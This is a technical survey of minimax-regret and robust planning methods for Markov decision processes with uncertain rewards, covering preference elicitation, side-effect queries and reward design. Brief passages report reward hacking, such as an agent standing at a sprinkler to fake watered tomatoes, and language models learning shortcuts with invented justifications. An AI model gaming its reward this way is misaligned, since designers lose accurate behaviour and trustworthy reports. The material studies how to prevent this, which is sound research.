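The usual way to solve an MDP is backward induction, which finds the best action at the last step, then at the step before, and so on. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) shows that regret under a single known model can be computed backward in the same way. The regret from a state is the value lost by taking the current action instead of the best one, plus the expected regret from the next state.

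Maximising regret separately at each step causes a problem because the adversary can then use a different reward each time. Suppose the robot must cross either the tulips or the roses on each of two days. The designer cares about only one kind of flower and loses 1 unit each time the robot crosses it, but she doesn't know which kind it is. If the robot crosses the tulips on both days, her maximum regret is 2. If it crosses the tulips and then the roses, her regret is 1 whichever flowers she cares about. Backward induction misses this advantage of alternating. It gives both plans a maximum regret of 2, because the adversary can make her care about tulips on the first day and roses on the second.

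Rigter and colleagues prove that backward induction is exact when the uncertainties at different states and actions are independent. When they are linked, as in the flower example, it can overestimate regret and lead to overly cautious policies. As a compromise, Rigter and colleagues let the adversary change the model only every n steps. A larger n gives a better approximation but takes more computation.

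### Policies that could be best

The competing policy in the subproblem is always optimal for some reward in the polytope. Regan and Boutilier call such policies nondominated. If the designer has a list of all of them, she no longer needs the integer switches. For each policy on the list, she solves a small linear program to find the reward under which it beats her current policy by the most, and she takes the largest of these margins. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) found this roughly ten times faster than the integer program on problems with three to seven states.

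To build the list, the paper adapts Witness, an algorithm for problems in which the agent cannot observe the state directly. The search starts by finding the best policy for an arbitrary reward in the polytope. It then considers small changes to each policy on the list, such as taking action a once in state s and following the old policy afterwards. For each change, a linear program checks whether there is a reward under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. If there is, the search adds the best policy for that reward. The list is complete when no change to any listed policy yields such a reward, because if a policy is not optimal for a given reward, at least one such change improves it.

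Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, speed up the search by using the geometry of the polytope. The rewards for which a given policy is optimal form a region with flat boundaries. The algorithm calculates these boundaries, finds the best policy on the other side of each one, and repeats the process from there. In the lawn example, let w be the weight on speed, so that crossing the lawn is worth 10w, the path 6 and the road 8 − 4w. If the algorithm starts at w = 1, where the lawn is best, it crosses one boundary at w = 0.6, where the path becomes best, and another at w = 0.5, where the road does. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies. The Witness-style search slows down more sharply because each of its linear programs has a constraint for every policy already on the list.

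The number of nondominated policies depends more on how many unknown numbers the reward contains than on how many states there are. In the 2010 tests with 64 states, the average rose from about 2 policies with two unknown numbers to about 6,100 with eight, and the average time to find them rose from about one second to 22 hours. With two unknown numbers, increasing the states from 4 to 64 raised the average only from about 3 policies to 11. But these counts vary widely between sets of test problems. Oh and Kim's problems with 64 states and four unknown numbers averaged about 10,700 nondominated policies, compared with 10 in the earlier tests.

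A partial list is often good enough. Let ε be the most the designer could lose, under any reward in the polytope, by using the best policy on the partial list instead of the best policy overall. If she leaves the gravel path off the list, ε is about 0.29, which is the path's advantage over both other routes at w = 4/7. The 2010 paper proves that the minimax regret calculated from the partial list is at most ε too low, and that the chosen policy's maximum regret is at most 2ε above the minimum.

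The Witness-style search does not calculate ε as it runs. Regan and Boutilier later developed a method that does, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, by checking the corners of each policy's region. As the designer's answers to questions shrink the polytope, the method can also drop policies that are no longer nondominated and use the time saved to add better ones.

| Method | Problem | Result |
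|---|---|---|
| Fractional switches, 2009 | 90 states, 10 actions, 900 rewards | Under 3 seconds per calculation |
| Witness-style search, 2010 | 256 states, 5 actions, 6 unknown numbers | 500 policies in under 2 hours, then under 0.4 seconds per calculation, with an error below 2% |
| Region corners, 2011 | 3,012 state-action pairs, 12 unknown numbers | At most 1 second per calculation, using under 5% of the nondominated policies |
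| Approximate geometric traversal, 2012 | 64 states, 5 actions, 4 unknown numbers | About 840 policies in 33 seconds, with an error below 1% |

The long searches in the second row happen once, before the designer answers any questions. The third row concerns a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The unknown numbers include how bad it is to interrupt someone and how much a delay matters.

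### Maximin and the need to randomise

Maximin avoids the difficult subproblem. For a fixed policy, the adversary only has to minimise r · μ, which is linear in r because no competing policy changes with the reward. Grand-Clément shows that the whole problem is then a single linear program. If the uncertainty set is a list of rewards r₁, …, r_K, the designer maximises t subject to t ≤ rᵢ · μ for every i. If it is a polytope, she can use duality to replace the adversary's minimisation with an equivalent maximisation, without listing the corners. This works even if her uncertainties about different states are linked, as in the flower example. Regan and Boutilier also found that maximin took much less time to compute than minimax regret.

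The easier calculation can give a different policy, though. In an example from Xu, action A is worth between 0 and 3, and action B between 1 and 2. Maximin selects B, which is always worth at least 1. But if A is worth 3 and B only 1, the designer loses 2 by choosing B. She could also lose 2 by choosing A, since A might be worth 0 and B 2. Tossing a fair coin halves her expected loss in both cases, so it is the minimax-regret policy, with a maximum regret of 1.

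Maximin sometimes requires randomising, though it did not in the lawn example. Grand-Clément describes a single state with two actions, where one gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other gives 0, and the designer doesn't know which is which. A robot that always takes the same action may get no reward, whereas one that tosses a fair coin at each step gets 0.5 per step on average. With γ = 0.9, its expected discounted total is 5.

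A robot that could see its rewards would do better, because after one coin toss it would know which action is rewarded, for an expected total of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. Under the standard definition, however, a policy can react to states and past actions but not to rewards. This restriction fits cases where the robot can't see the designer's true utility. If the uncertainty set also includes mixtures of the two rewards, seeing rewards does not improve the worst case. Under an equal mixture, both actions give a reward of 0.5, so no policy can total more than 5.

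### Recent methods and practical sizes

A designer who wants a deterministic policy has to solve for one separately, because replacing each randomised choice with its most likely action may not give the best one. Suppose there are three actions, with regrets of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6) under two possible utilities. The best randomised policy mixes the first two actions equally, for a maximum expected regret of 5. The best deterministic choice is the third action, with a maximum regret of 6, whereas either action from the mixture has a maximum regret of 10.

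Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, solve this version exactly for a finite list of models, which may differ in their transition probabilities as well as their rewards. They prove that it is also NP-hard. Their algorithm, KAPS, repeatedly splits the set of policies into groups by restricting which actions each state allows, and discards a group once a lower bound shows that no policy in it can beat the best one found so far. In the tests, its policies were about as good as those from earlier methods, but KAPS proved them optimal much more often.

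KAPS can also prepare several policies for cases where the designer will learn the true model shortly before the robot starts work. Across the paper's test problems, adding a second policy reduced the maximum regret the most, often to nearly zero. Similarly, in the lawn example, if the designer prepares only the lawn and road policies and learns the weight on speed before the robot leaves, she never loses more than 0.29.

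*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for problems too large for a table of states and actions. It alternates between making the utility worse for the current policy and improving the policy against that utility. The paper tests the method on making a language model safer. The method optimises worst-case value rather than regret, and in general it is guaranteed only to approach a point where small changes to the policy no longer help.

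The size of problem a designer can solve depends mainly on how she describes her uncertainty. If she uses maximin, or minimax regret over a short list of rewards, she can solve problems about as large as her linear-programming software can handle, provided the transition probabilities are known and the robot may randomise. For minimax regret over a polytope, the published tests reach hundreds of states when the reward has up to a dozen unknown numbers. Those tests used computers from 2009 to 2012. The same programs would run faster today, but the number of nondominated policies would be just as large, so the designer has a practical reason to keep the number of unknowns small.

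## Asking the designer: questions chosen to reduce regret

If the smallest worst-case regret is still too large, the designer can shrink her uncertainty set by answering questions. Regan and Boutilier do this in a loop. A program computes the minimax-regret policy for the current set, along with the reward and competing policy that make its regret largest. If the designer can accept that regret, she uses the policy. Otherwise, the program asks her a question, removes every reward that conflicts with her answer, and repeats the computation.

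The designer's worst-case regret never rises as she answers questions, because each answer leaves the adversary fewer rewards to choose from. Since regret has the same units as reward, she can compare what she might still lose with the trouble of answering another question.

### Bound queries

Regan and Boutilier use bound queries, which have the form "Is the reward for taking action a in state s at least b?" Either answer adds one linear inequality, so the set remains a polytope and the same linear programs still work.

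In the flower-bed example, crossing is worth 1 − c in total and the footpath 0.5, with c between 0 and 2. The designer's minimax-regret policy crosses the bed a quarter of the time and has a maximum regret of 0.375. The program's first question is whether the reward for crossing, −c, is at least −1. If she says no, c is between 1 and 2, so the footpath is best and her regret is zero. If she says yes, c is between 0 and 1 and the minimax regret is 0.25. A second question, whether −c is at least −0.5, then settles the route. She needs at most two answers, even though they narrow c only to a range of half a unit or more.

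A number like −1 may mean little to her, so Regan and Boutilier recast the question as a standard gamble, in which she compares an outcome with a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. Suppose the best is a step at the customer's door, worth 1, and the worst is wrecking the greenhouse, worth −3. A fair coin toss between them has an expected reward of −1, so the program can ask whether she would rather the robot cross the flower bed or take that gamble, and it can change the odds to test a different bound.

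The designer no longer has to assign a number to the flowers, but she still has to judge one step in isolation. The experts in Booth and colleagues' study showed how easily people give a step credit for what it leads to. If she likes the shortcut across the flower bed because it leads to the customer, she will also overrate crossing the bed when it appears in a gamble.

### Which question to ask

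Let Δ(s, a) be the gap between the highest and lowest values that r(s, a) takes in the set. A simple rule is to find the state-action pair with the largest gap and ask whether its reward is above the midpoint of that range, so that either answer halves the gap. This rule reduces uncertainty quickly but takes no account of whether the reward affects the decision.

Regan and Boutilier's alternative, the current-solution rule, weights each gap by how often the relevant policies collect that reward. Let μ be the occupancy measure of the current minimax-regret policy and ν that of the adversary's competing policy. The program asks about the state and action with the highest score, again at the midpoint:

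score(s, a) = Δ(s, a) · max{μ(s, a), ν(s, a)}

If neither policy ever takes action a in state s, that reward contributes nothing to the difference between them, and its score is zero.

Suppose there is also a pond by the depot. A robot that drives into it gets stuck, and the designer puts the reward for this between −10 and 0. The pond can never be the best route, since it is worth at most 0 and the footpath is worth 0.5. Under the gap-halving rule, the program still asks three questions about the pond, reducing its gap from 10 to 1.25, before it asks about the flower bed, whose gap is 2. Under the current-solution rule, it asks about the flower bed first. The current-solution rule is still a heuristic, because a question about an unvisited state sometimes reveals a good third route.

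Both rules look only one question ahead. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) plan a whole series of questions, assuming the answers will be as unhelpful as possible. This gives a guarantee on the final recommendation, but the planning problem is NP-hard in general. When each question can depend on earlier answers, they use a conservative approximation.

Vayanos and colleagues also use a different kind of question, in which the user compares two complete options. They apply it to a housing agency in Los Angeles that must choose a policy for allocating scarce homes. The agency's staff can say which of two policies they prefer, but would struggle to state exact weights for fairness and efficiency. Vayanos and colleagues also show that the best questions for maximin can differ from those for minimax regret, so the designer should choose a decision rule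 before she starts answering.

### How many answers it takes

Regan and Boutilier tested the loop on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. With the current-solution rule, maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The answers left 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards unresolved (compared with 15.6% under gap-halving), so most of what the designer did not know about her rewards made no difference to which policy was best.

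In the problem of sharing computing resources between two servers, the questions chosen to reduce regret covered about 12% of the reward space, while a maximin version of the procedure covered 68%. One likely reason is that a reward every policy has to collect still affects the worst-case value, so maximin can lead the program to ask about it, but that reward cancels out when regret is calculated.

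A hundred questions is still a lot for a person. According to Vayanos and colleagues, preference surveys usually ask about ten questions, to avoid tiring people. The designer could stop early and accept some regret, or she could describe her reward with fewer numbers. Regan and Boutilier (2011) take the second approach in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*. They assume the reward is a sum of contributions from individual features of the state, so the designer can answer questions about features instead of about every state and action.

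### Side effects the user never mentioned

A bound query concerns a reward the designer already knows she is unsure about. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, start instead with things the user never mentioned. In their example, a user tells a robot to turn off a switch as quickly as is safe. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and some of those also require moving a box that might contain something fragile.

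The robot describes the world as a list of features, such as its own location, the position of each door and the cleanliness of the carpet. It sorts them into three classes:

- free features, which it knows it may change
- locked features, which it knows it must not change
- unknown features, which the user may or may not mind it changing

By default, the robot treats unknown features as locked. It follows the best policy that never enters a state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. In the linear program, this means setting the occupancy of those states to zero.

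This is safe but may be slow, so the robot can ask one question about up to k unknown features. It first works out which features are relevant, meaning that the best policy would change them under some combination of permissions. The DomPolicies algorithm starts by treating every unknown feature as free to change and finding the best policy. It notes which features that policy changes, locks different subsets of them, and solves again until no new features appear. In the switch example, the carpet, one door and two boxes are relevant, while another door and a third box are not. The algorithm can skip 11 of the 16 subsets of the four relevant features because it has already found the best policy for them.

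To see how the robot chooses its question, suppose the routes take the following times.

| Route | Unknown features changed | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 4 |
| Past box 1 | Box 1, door | 6 |
| Past box 2 | Box 2, door | 7 |
| Around the boxes | Door | 9 |
| The long way | None | 15 |

If the robot can ask about only one feature, it should ask about the carpet. In the worst case, the user refuses but would have allowed the door, so the robot takes 15 steps instead of 9, a regret of 6. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the user would have allowed only the carpet, so the robot takes 15 steps instead of 4, a regret of 11. If it can ask about two features, the carpet and the door are the best pair, with a maximum regret of 3.

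In general, let F be the set of features the user would really allow the robot to change, and let u(q, F) be the value of the best safe policy after the robot asks query q and hears the answer. The robot picks the query that minimises

MR(q) = max over q′ and F of [u(q′, F) − u(q, F)]

where q′ is any other query about k relevant features. Regret here measures the quality of the question. It counts only task reward, since the robot never changes a feature without permission.

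Checking every possible query takes too long when there are many features. The algorithm MMRQ-k starts with one query, finds the policy an adversary would choose to maximize that query's regret, and adds to a pool the features that this policy changes. It considers only queries drawn from the pool and skips any that cover no more of an adversary's route than a query it has already evaluated. It stops when the pool no longer grows and no queries remain to check. Zhang and colleagues prove that neither shortcut makes the algorithm miss the minimax-regret query.

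Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials in a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. MMRQ-k found queries as good as those from an exhaustive search and scaled much better as k grew. A faster greedy method, which builds its query from one adversarial policy at a time, did well when k was small but did worse when there were more possible queries to choose from. The gap was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features. In a small example from their slides, the greedy pair of features has a worst-case regret of 10, while the best pair has 1. The greedy method can ask only about features on the single best route, which can leave the robot with high regret if the user refuses part of that route.

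An approximate search may find a worse question, but it cannot make the robot less safe, because the robot still acts only on permissions it has received. However, the user can only give permission to dirty the carpet outright, not on the condition that doing so saves ten minutes. Zhang and colleagues sketch an extension in which some permissions carry conditions, such as permission to leave a door open as long as the robot closes it before the end.

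Sometimes the robot knows no safe way to finish the task. For this case, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, use probabilities rather than minimax regret, and the robot aims to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. Suppose one route changes features 1 and 2, and another changes features 1 and 3. Feature 1 has a 50% chance of being free to change, and the others have a 60% chance each. If the robot picks the route most likely to be safe and first asks about the feature on it that is most likely to be free, it asks 2.24 questions on average. If it first asks about feature 1, it averages 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes. The paper's heuristics take account of this overlap between routes, and in grids with up to 14 carpets they needed nearly as few questions as the optimal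 strategy.

### Repairing a reward by comparing behaviour

Feature questions require someone to name the thing at stake. A designer can instead watch what the agent does and say whether she likes it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such judgements to correct a proxy reward that she has already written. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair or PBRR, adds a learned correction g to the proxy:

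repaired reward = proxy reward + g

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its runs with runs of a reference policy. The person says which run in each pair is better. The method then refits g to all the answers so far and trains a new policy.

Many corrections to the proxy would fit the same answers. If the person prefers run A but the proxy ranks B higher, a correction could raise the reward for A or lower it for B. PBRR favours lowering the reward for B by penalising any correction to A. When the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, it penalises corrections to both runs. The penalties fade as evidence accumulates, so PBRR can eventually raise rewards that are too low.

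One test task shows why this helps. An agent should water all the tomatoes in a grid, but the proxy also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered. The reference policy waters only a few tomatoes, but people would still prefer that to standing at the sprinkler. With an ordinary preference-learning method, the correction raises the reward for watering those few tomatoes, and the agent learns to copy the reference policy. PBRR instead lowers the reward for the sprinkler. The proxy still rewards watering, so the agent learns to water the other tomatoes too.

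The other tasks were controlling traffic, giving insulin to a simulated diabetic patient and setting pandemic restrictions. By the end of training, PBRR matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from scratch, on all four tasks. It also outperformed the reference policy on every task. In follow-up runs with nine random seeds, its advantage over every alternative was statistically significant in at least one round on each task except traffic. But PBRR depends on the designer's proxy being informative. When the experimenters replaced the tomato proxy with a random function, PBRR did not recover good behaviour.

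Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a regret bound, though this is not regret over an uncertainty set. It is the total value lost, under the true reward, by the policies the method tries while it learns. With T rounds and d known features, and when the effects of actions are known, the total grows roughly as

√d · √(dT) = d√T

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The average loss per round therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. The proof assumes that a run's true value is linear in the known features and that the answers follow a particular model of noise.

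The bound also applies only to a variant that sometimes compares other policies to resolve uncertainty. Finding those policies is intractable with neural networks, so this step was left out of the experiments. A separate theorem covers the version that was tested. It assumes error-free answers based on how far each run falls short of optimal behaviour, and comparisons between all possible runs of the two policies. Under these assumptions, once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. It may still not be the best policy, because if the proxy badly underrates a good option, the agent may never try it and the option will not be compared with others.

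### Wrong answers

The basic regret loop treats every answer as certain. Suppose the true penalty for crossing the flower bed is 0.1, but the designer misreads the first question and says it is more than 1. The program reports zero regret and sends the robot along the footpath, which leaves her 0.4 worse off. The program cannot detect the mistake because each question concerns a value inside the current range, so either answer is consistent with her earlier ones. To catch a mistake, it would have to ask about something she has apparently already settled.

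The dangerous answers are those in which the designer misunderstands the question. Small errors do less damage. Suppose the set consists of separate bounds on each reward, and no answer misplaces a bound by more than ε. Then some reward function in the set is within ε of the true one everywhere. The counts of two policies differ by at most 2/(1 − γ) in total, so her true regret exceeds the reported figure by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 4ε for the delivery robot.

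Regan and Boutilier let the designer say that she is not sure, but leave noisy answers to future work. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) argues that minimax-regret elicitation does not suit realistic tasks where people give inaccurate and inconsistent feedback. Vayanos and colleagues later dealt with part of this problem by putting limits on the size of the errors. Their method keeps utilities that conflict only slightly with an answer instead of removing them. They report that results get only mildly worse if the designer misjudges how noisy her answers are.

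Choosing questions by regret may also make them easier to answer. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020), a program asks users to choose between two paths, selected so that each would be a serious mistake if the other were right. One path therefore tends to be much better than the other. Simulated users chose the better path with an average probability of 0.94, higher than with questions chosen for their information content. In a driving task, the probability was 0.96 with regret-based questions and 0.92 with information-based ones. But the simulation assumes that people err less when the difference between paths is large, and it does not test whether they understand what they are comparing.

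PBRR also allows for random errors. In the tomato task, slightly noisier answers made no difference, but performance fell when the experimenters doubled the noise, so that a pair the simulated judge had ranked correctly 90% of the time was ranked correctly only 75% of the time. The number of answers is a bigger obstacle. Each round used 361 comparisons in the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. A simulated judge that used the true reward answered all of them.

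### Questions nobody thinks to ask

In the wet-cement example, the designer never thought of the cement, so the gap for the footpath's reward is zero and neither of Regan and Boutilier's rules will ever select that reward for a question. Her regret can therefore fall to zero even if the robot ruins the path.

Zhang and colleagues' robot could do better here. If its features include the smoothness of the path's surface, the robot treats that feature as unknown by default and avoids changing it until someone says it may. The user does not have to remember the cement, but someone must have included the surface in the list of features. The 2020 paper explicitly takes the feature representation as given and assumes that the human understands it. Both papers also assume that permissions are independent, so the robot learns nothing about one box from finding out that another is fragile.

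In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let people react to actions instead of features. Their robot can ask for approval, corrections or demonstrations, and it asks more often in groups of states where earlier feedback contradicted its predictions. A person could object to footprints in the cement without anyone having listed cement as a concern. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' robot, this one initially assumes that none of its actions has bad side effects. It also needs suitable features to generalise from the feedback. In one task, breaking a vase on a hard floor is worse than breaking one on a carpet, and the robot could not learn this difference from feedback if its description of the state left out the type of floor.

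Comparing whole runs, as in PBRR, needs even less foresight from the designer, and in the pandemic task it corrected an omission. The proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns, so the agent kept restrictions high even when infections were low. The simulated judge's reward included that cost, so every comparison took it into account, whereas a person comparing charts of infections and economic output would have to notice it herself.

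## From a robust policy to a reward that produces it

If some regret remains after the last question, the designer is left with a minimax-regret policy. For the robot choosing between lawn, gravel path and road, this policy is to take the path 80% of the time and the lawn 20%, and its largest expected regret is 3.2. She can program this mixture into the robot directly, but no reward will reliably produce it.

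### Why no reward secures the mixture

The natural reward to try is a weighted average of her two utilities, with weight w on "only speed matters".

| Weight w | Lawn | Path | Road | Best response | Largest regret it can leave her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 6 | 6.2 | Road | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.8 | Path | 4 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 5.6 | Lawn, path or any mixture of them | 8 |
| 0.65 | 6.5 | 6 | 5.4 | Lawn | 8 |

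The 80/20 mixture is a best response only at w = 0.6, the least favourable prior. But at that weight the robot is indifferent between lawn and path, so it may cross the lawn every time, and then her regret is 8 if the lawn matters. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the path is the only best response and her regret is at most 4.

No other reward can guarantee her a regret below 4. A mixture of routes never scores more than the best route in it, so a single route is always among the robot's best responses, and the robot may choose it. Every single route has a largest regret of at least 4. Controlling the reward instead of the policy therefore raises the lowest regret she can guarantee from 3.2 to 4.

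The same reasoning applies to any MDP. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope whose corners correspond to unrandomised policies, and a linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) uses this to prove that some goals have no equivalent reward. One example is exploration, where the agent should spread its visits across states as evenly as possible and may have to randomise to do so.

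*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patrolling agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves by a fair coin toss solves the problem exactly. The designer could instead try to produce this behavior with a reward of 1 per step at the base and a fixed reward per step in each region. If both region rewards are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, so at least one region gets less than a third. If one region's reward is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays there forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy gets the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor the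 coin toss over any other policy.

Maximin has this problem too. In Grand-Clément's example, only one of two actions is valuable to the designer and she doesn't know which, so she wants the agent to toss a coin at each step. A reward that averages the two possibilities is the same for either action, so the agent may pick one and repeat it forever, and she gets nothing if it is the wrong one.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank all policies as the designer's objective does, not just to share its optimum, because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy. They prove that a single reward can reproduce the ranking of an objective built from several rewards only if that objective is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. No single reward can reproduce the maximin ranking unless the same one of the original rewards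 gives the lowest value for every policy. In the delivery example, a weight of 0.55 ranks the three routes in order of their largest regret. At 0.58 the path still ranks first, but the lawn (5.8) now beats the road (5.68), so a robot that narrowly misses the optimum is more likely to end up on the lawn.

### Who breaks the tie

Wu and colleagues distinguish two values for any reward the designer might set. The optimistic value is what she gets if the agent breaks ties in her favour, and the pessimistic value is what she gets if it breaks them against her.

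In the main setting, the designer can only add non-negative rewards at certain states, up to a fixed budget. The motivating case is a network defender who places decoys to draw an attacker away from real targets. In one example, an attacker on a four-by-four grid can reach a target worth 3 or a target worth 2, and the defender can put up to 1 unit of reward on a decoy on the way to the lesser target. She earns 1 if the attacker visits the decoy. If she spends the whole budget, both routes are worth 3 to the attacker, so her optimistic value is 1 and her pessimistic value is 0. If she spends any less, the attacker goes to the better target and she earns nothing.

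The traditional remedy is to adjust the reward slightly until the agent has a single best response. Here the designer has no budget left for that, and even a larger budget might not make the best response unique. For example, Wu and colleagues remove an obstacle from the grid so that two routes pass through the decoy on the way to the lesser target, and these routes are equally good for the attacker under every allocation. The tie does no harm because they are equally good for the defender too. The designer doesn't need a unique best response, as long as all the best responses are good for her.

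If the response the designer wants is a mixture, adjusting the reward cannot help. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) describes a leader who does best when the follower splits its choices evenly between two actions. The follower is willing to do this at only one of the leader's possible commitments, where it is indifferent between the actions. At every other commitment it always takes the same action, so even a commitment very close to that one does not produce a nearly even split. Likewise, the delivery robot always takes the path at w = 0.599 and always crosses the lawn at w = 0.601.

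In *The Policy Cliff*, Xingcheng Xu (2025) argues that ties are common when developers train language models by reinforcement learning, because many different answers can earn the same reward. A reward for correct final answers alone does not favour sound reasoning over a shortcut with an invented justification. A small bonus for format or a small penalty for length can then change the model's behaviour abruptly. This change is hard to detect from the model's score, because if no reward changes by more than ε, the best attainable value changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), however much the policy changes. When w rises from 0.59 to 0.61, the delivery robot's best score rises only from 6 to 6.1, while the designer's largest regret doubles from 4 to 8.

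### Rewards at a safe distance from ties

Wu and colleagues choose a reward well inside the region where the agent behaves as the designer wants. For each agent behaviour, they take the set of allocations under which that behaviour is a best response. An allocation is an interior point of this set if every sufficiently small change to it stays in the set. Its margin is the largest c such that the behaviour remains a best response whenever the allocated amounts change by a total of at most c.

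An optimal interior-point allocation provably gives the defender her best possible payoff, however the attacker breaks ties. This still holds if the attacker misperceives the allocated rewards by a total of less than c. To see why tie-breaking doesn't matter, suppose the attacker were indifferent between a good response and one that visits the decoys less. Removing an arbitrarily small amount of reward from every decoy would make the good response strictly worse. It would then no longer be a best response, so the allocation could not have been an interior point.

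In the delivery example, a weight of 0.55 is the safest against errors in w, since it is 0.05 from either edge of the range in which the path wins. The path's lead is largest at w = 4/7, about 0.57, where it beats both alternatives by 0.29. At 0.55 it beats the road by 0.2.

That lead matters if the agent sometimes makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues model an agent that picks worse options less often but not never, with a parameter τ for how erratic it is. Let b be the difference in value to the agent between its best unrandomised response and the best one that falls short of it. The designer then receives at least the following fraction of her best payoff:

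1 − 2τ log|A| / (b(1 − γ))

where |A| is the number of actions. The guarantee is useful only when τ is small compared with b, and it becomes empty once the expression is negative.

An optimal interior-point allocation exists exactly when the defender can achieve her best optimistic payoff without using her whole budget. In the grid example, any budget above 1 is enough. Wu and colleagues also prove that if any optimal allocation is safe against unfavourable tie-breaking, an interior-point one exists.

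Finding the allocation with the largest margin takes two steps. The first is to compute the defender's best payoff. The second is to find an allocation x, a behaviour that earns this payoff, and the largest c for which the behaviour remains a best response when any one decoy's reward rises or falls by c. Checking one decoy at a time is enough because the set of allocations that support a given behaviour is convex. The best-response conditions involve binary variables, so the problem is a mixed-integer program, like the search for the worst reward in minimax regret.

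Wu and colleagues compared this with the standard method, which finds an optimal allocation while ignoring ties. They let the attacker choose the response that was worst for the defender among those within a tiny tolerance of the attacker's best.

| Test | Best payoff | Standard method, worst case | Interior point, worst case | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 grid | 0.433 | 0.398 | 0.433 | 0.087 |
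| 10 × 10 grid | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.495 | 0.061 |
| Attack on a computer network | 0.655 | 0.248 | 0.655 | 1.333 |

The benefit depends on whether the standard method happens to produce a tie. In the network test it did, and the defender could lose more than half her payoff. In the larger grid there was almost no benefit.

An interior point does not protect the defender against a very erratic attacker. In the larger grid with τ = 0.1, it earned her about 0.001, whereas an allocation designed for that τ would have earned 0.194. The computation was also slow for such small problems. On a laptop, the search for the largest margin typically took 10 to 20 steps of up to six minutes each.

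### When the designer does not know her own payoff

Here the defender is uncertain about the attacker's response but knows her own payoff. In the main results, that payoff comes from states where she can place rewards. Wu and colleagues give an example where it doesn't. Suppose she wants the attacker to pass through one square but can only reward a different square, which the attacker can reach equally well with or without passing through the first. The attacker is then indifferent between these routes at every positive reward, so an interior-point allocation can have an optimistic value of 1 and a pessimistic value of 0.

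For this general case, Wu and colleagues require the agent's behaviour to remain a best response when the reward of any state and action changes slightly. This stricter condition leaves the agent with only one best response, as measured by its occupancy. They leave open exactly when such a reward exists.

A designer who is unsure of her own utility may also need a mixture of policies. When her payoff is known, she can ignore mixtures. Wu and colleagues prove that if the optimal behaviour is a mixture, each unrandomised policy in it is equally good for her, because if one were better, she would have aimed for it instead. With an uncertainty set, however, the 80/20 mixture has a smaller maximum regret than either the path or the lawn. That mixture is a best response only on the boundary at w = 0.6, so there is no interior value of w to choose.

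She would have to solve a different problem, with BR(r) standing for the agent's best responses to reward r and U for her uncertainty set:

min over r of max over μ in BR(r) of max over u in U of R(μ, u)

The designer chooses the reward, the agent breaks ties in the worst way for her, and her utility turns out to be the least favorable one. In the delivery example, the answer is 4. If the list of possible utilities is short, she could replace the target payoff in the mixed-integer program with a limit on the regret under each utility, but Wu and colleagues' existence theorems do not cover that version.

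### Giving the agent more than a reward

She can do better than 4 if she gives the agent her uncertainty set and has it minimise the largest regret. Zhang and colleagues take this approach in their work on commitments, where an agent knows that its task is one of a list of MDPs. Their agent also sees the rewards it earns, so it can rule out some of the MDPs as it acts, and they prove that planning for this never increases the maximum regret. A delivery robot cannot learn the designer's utility this way unless someone tells it how she feels about the lawn. The approach also assumes that the robot's planner accepts a list of utilities, applies the regret rule as intended and randomises when the rule requires it. A standard reinforcement-learning program does not meet these conditions because it accepts only one reward.

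For agents too complex for tabular planning, the designer could use Liu and colleagues' training method for general utilities, which repeatedly adjusts the utility against the policy. Regret fits their framework, but it fits the easier version only when the adversary's problem is strongly concave. With a short list of utilities, the adversary chooses only the weights on the list, and regret is linear in those weights, so adding a small penalty would make the problem strongly concave. With a continuous range of rewards, regret is convex in the reward, so it does not meet the requirement. In either case, the designer needs to control the training procedure as well as the reward.

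### Agents that prefer to mix

A mixture can be the only best response if the agent's objective is not linear in its occupancy measure. Sinha shows this for risk-averse followers, since mixing can hedge against events outside their control. In tests with data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, simulated poachers spread their attacks more widely the more risk-averse they were.

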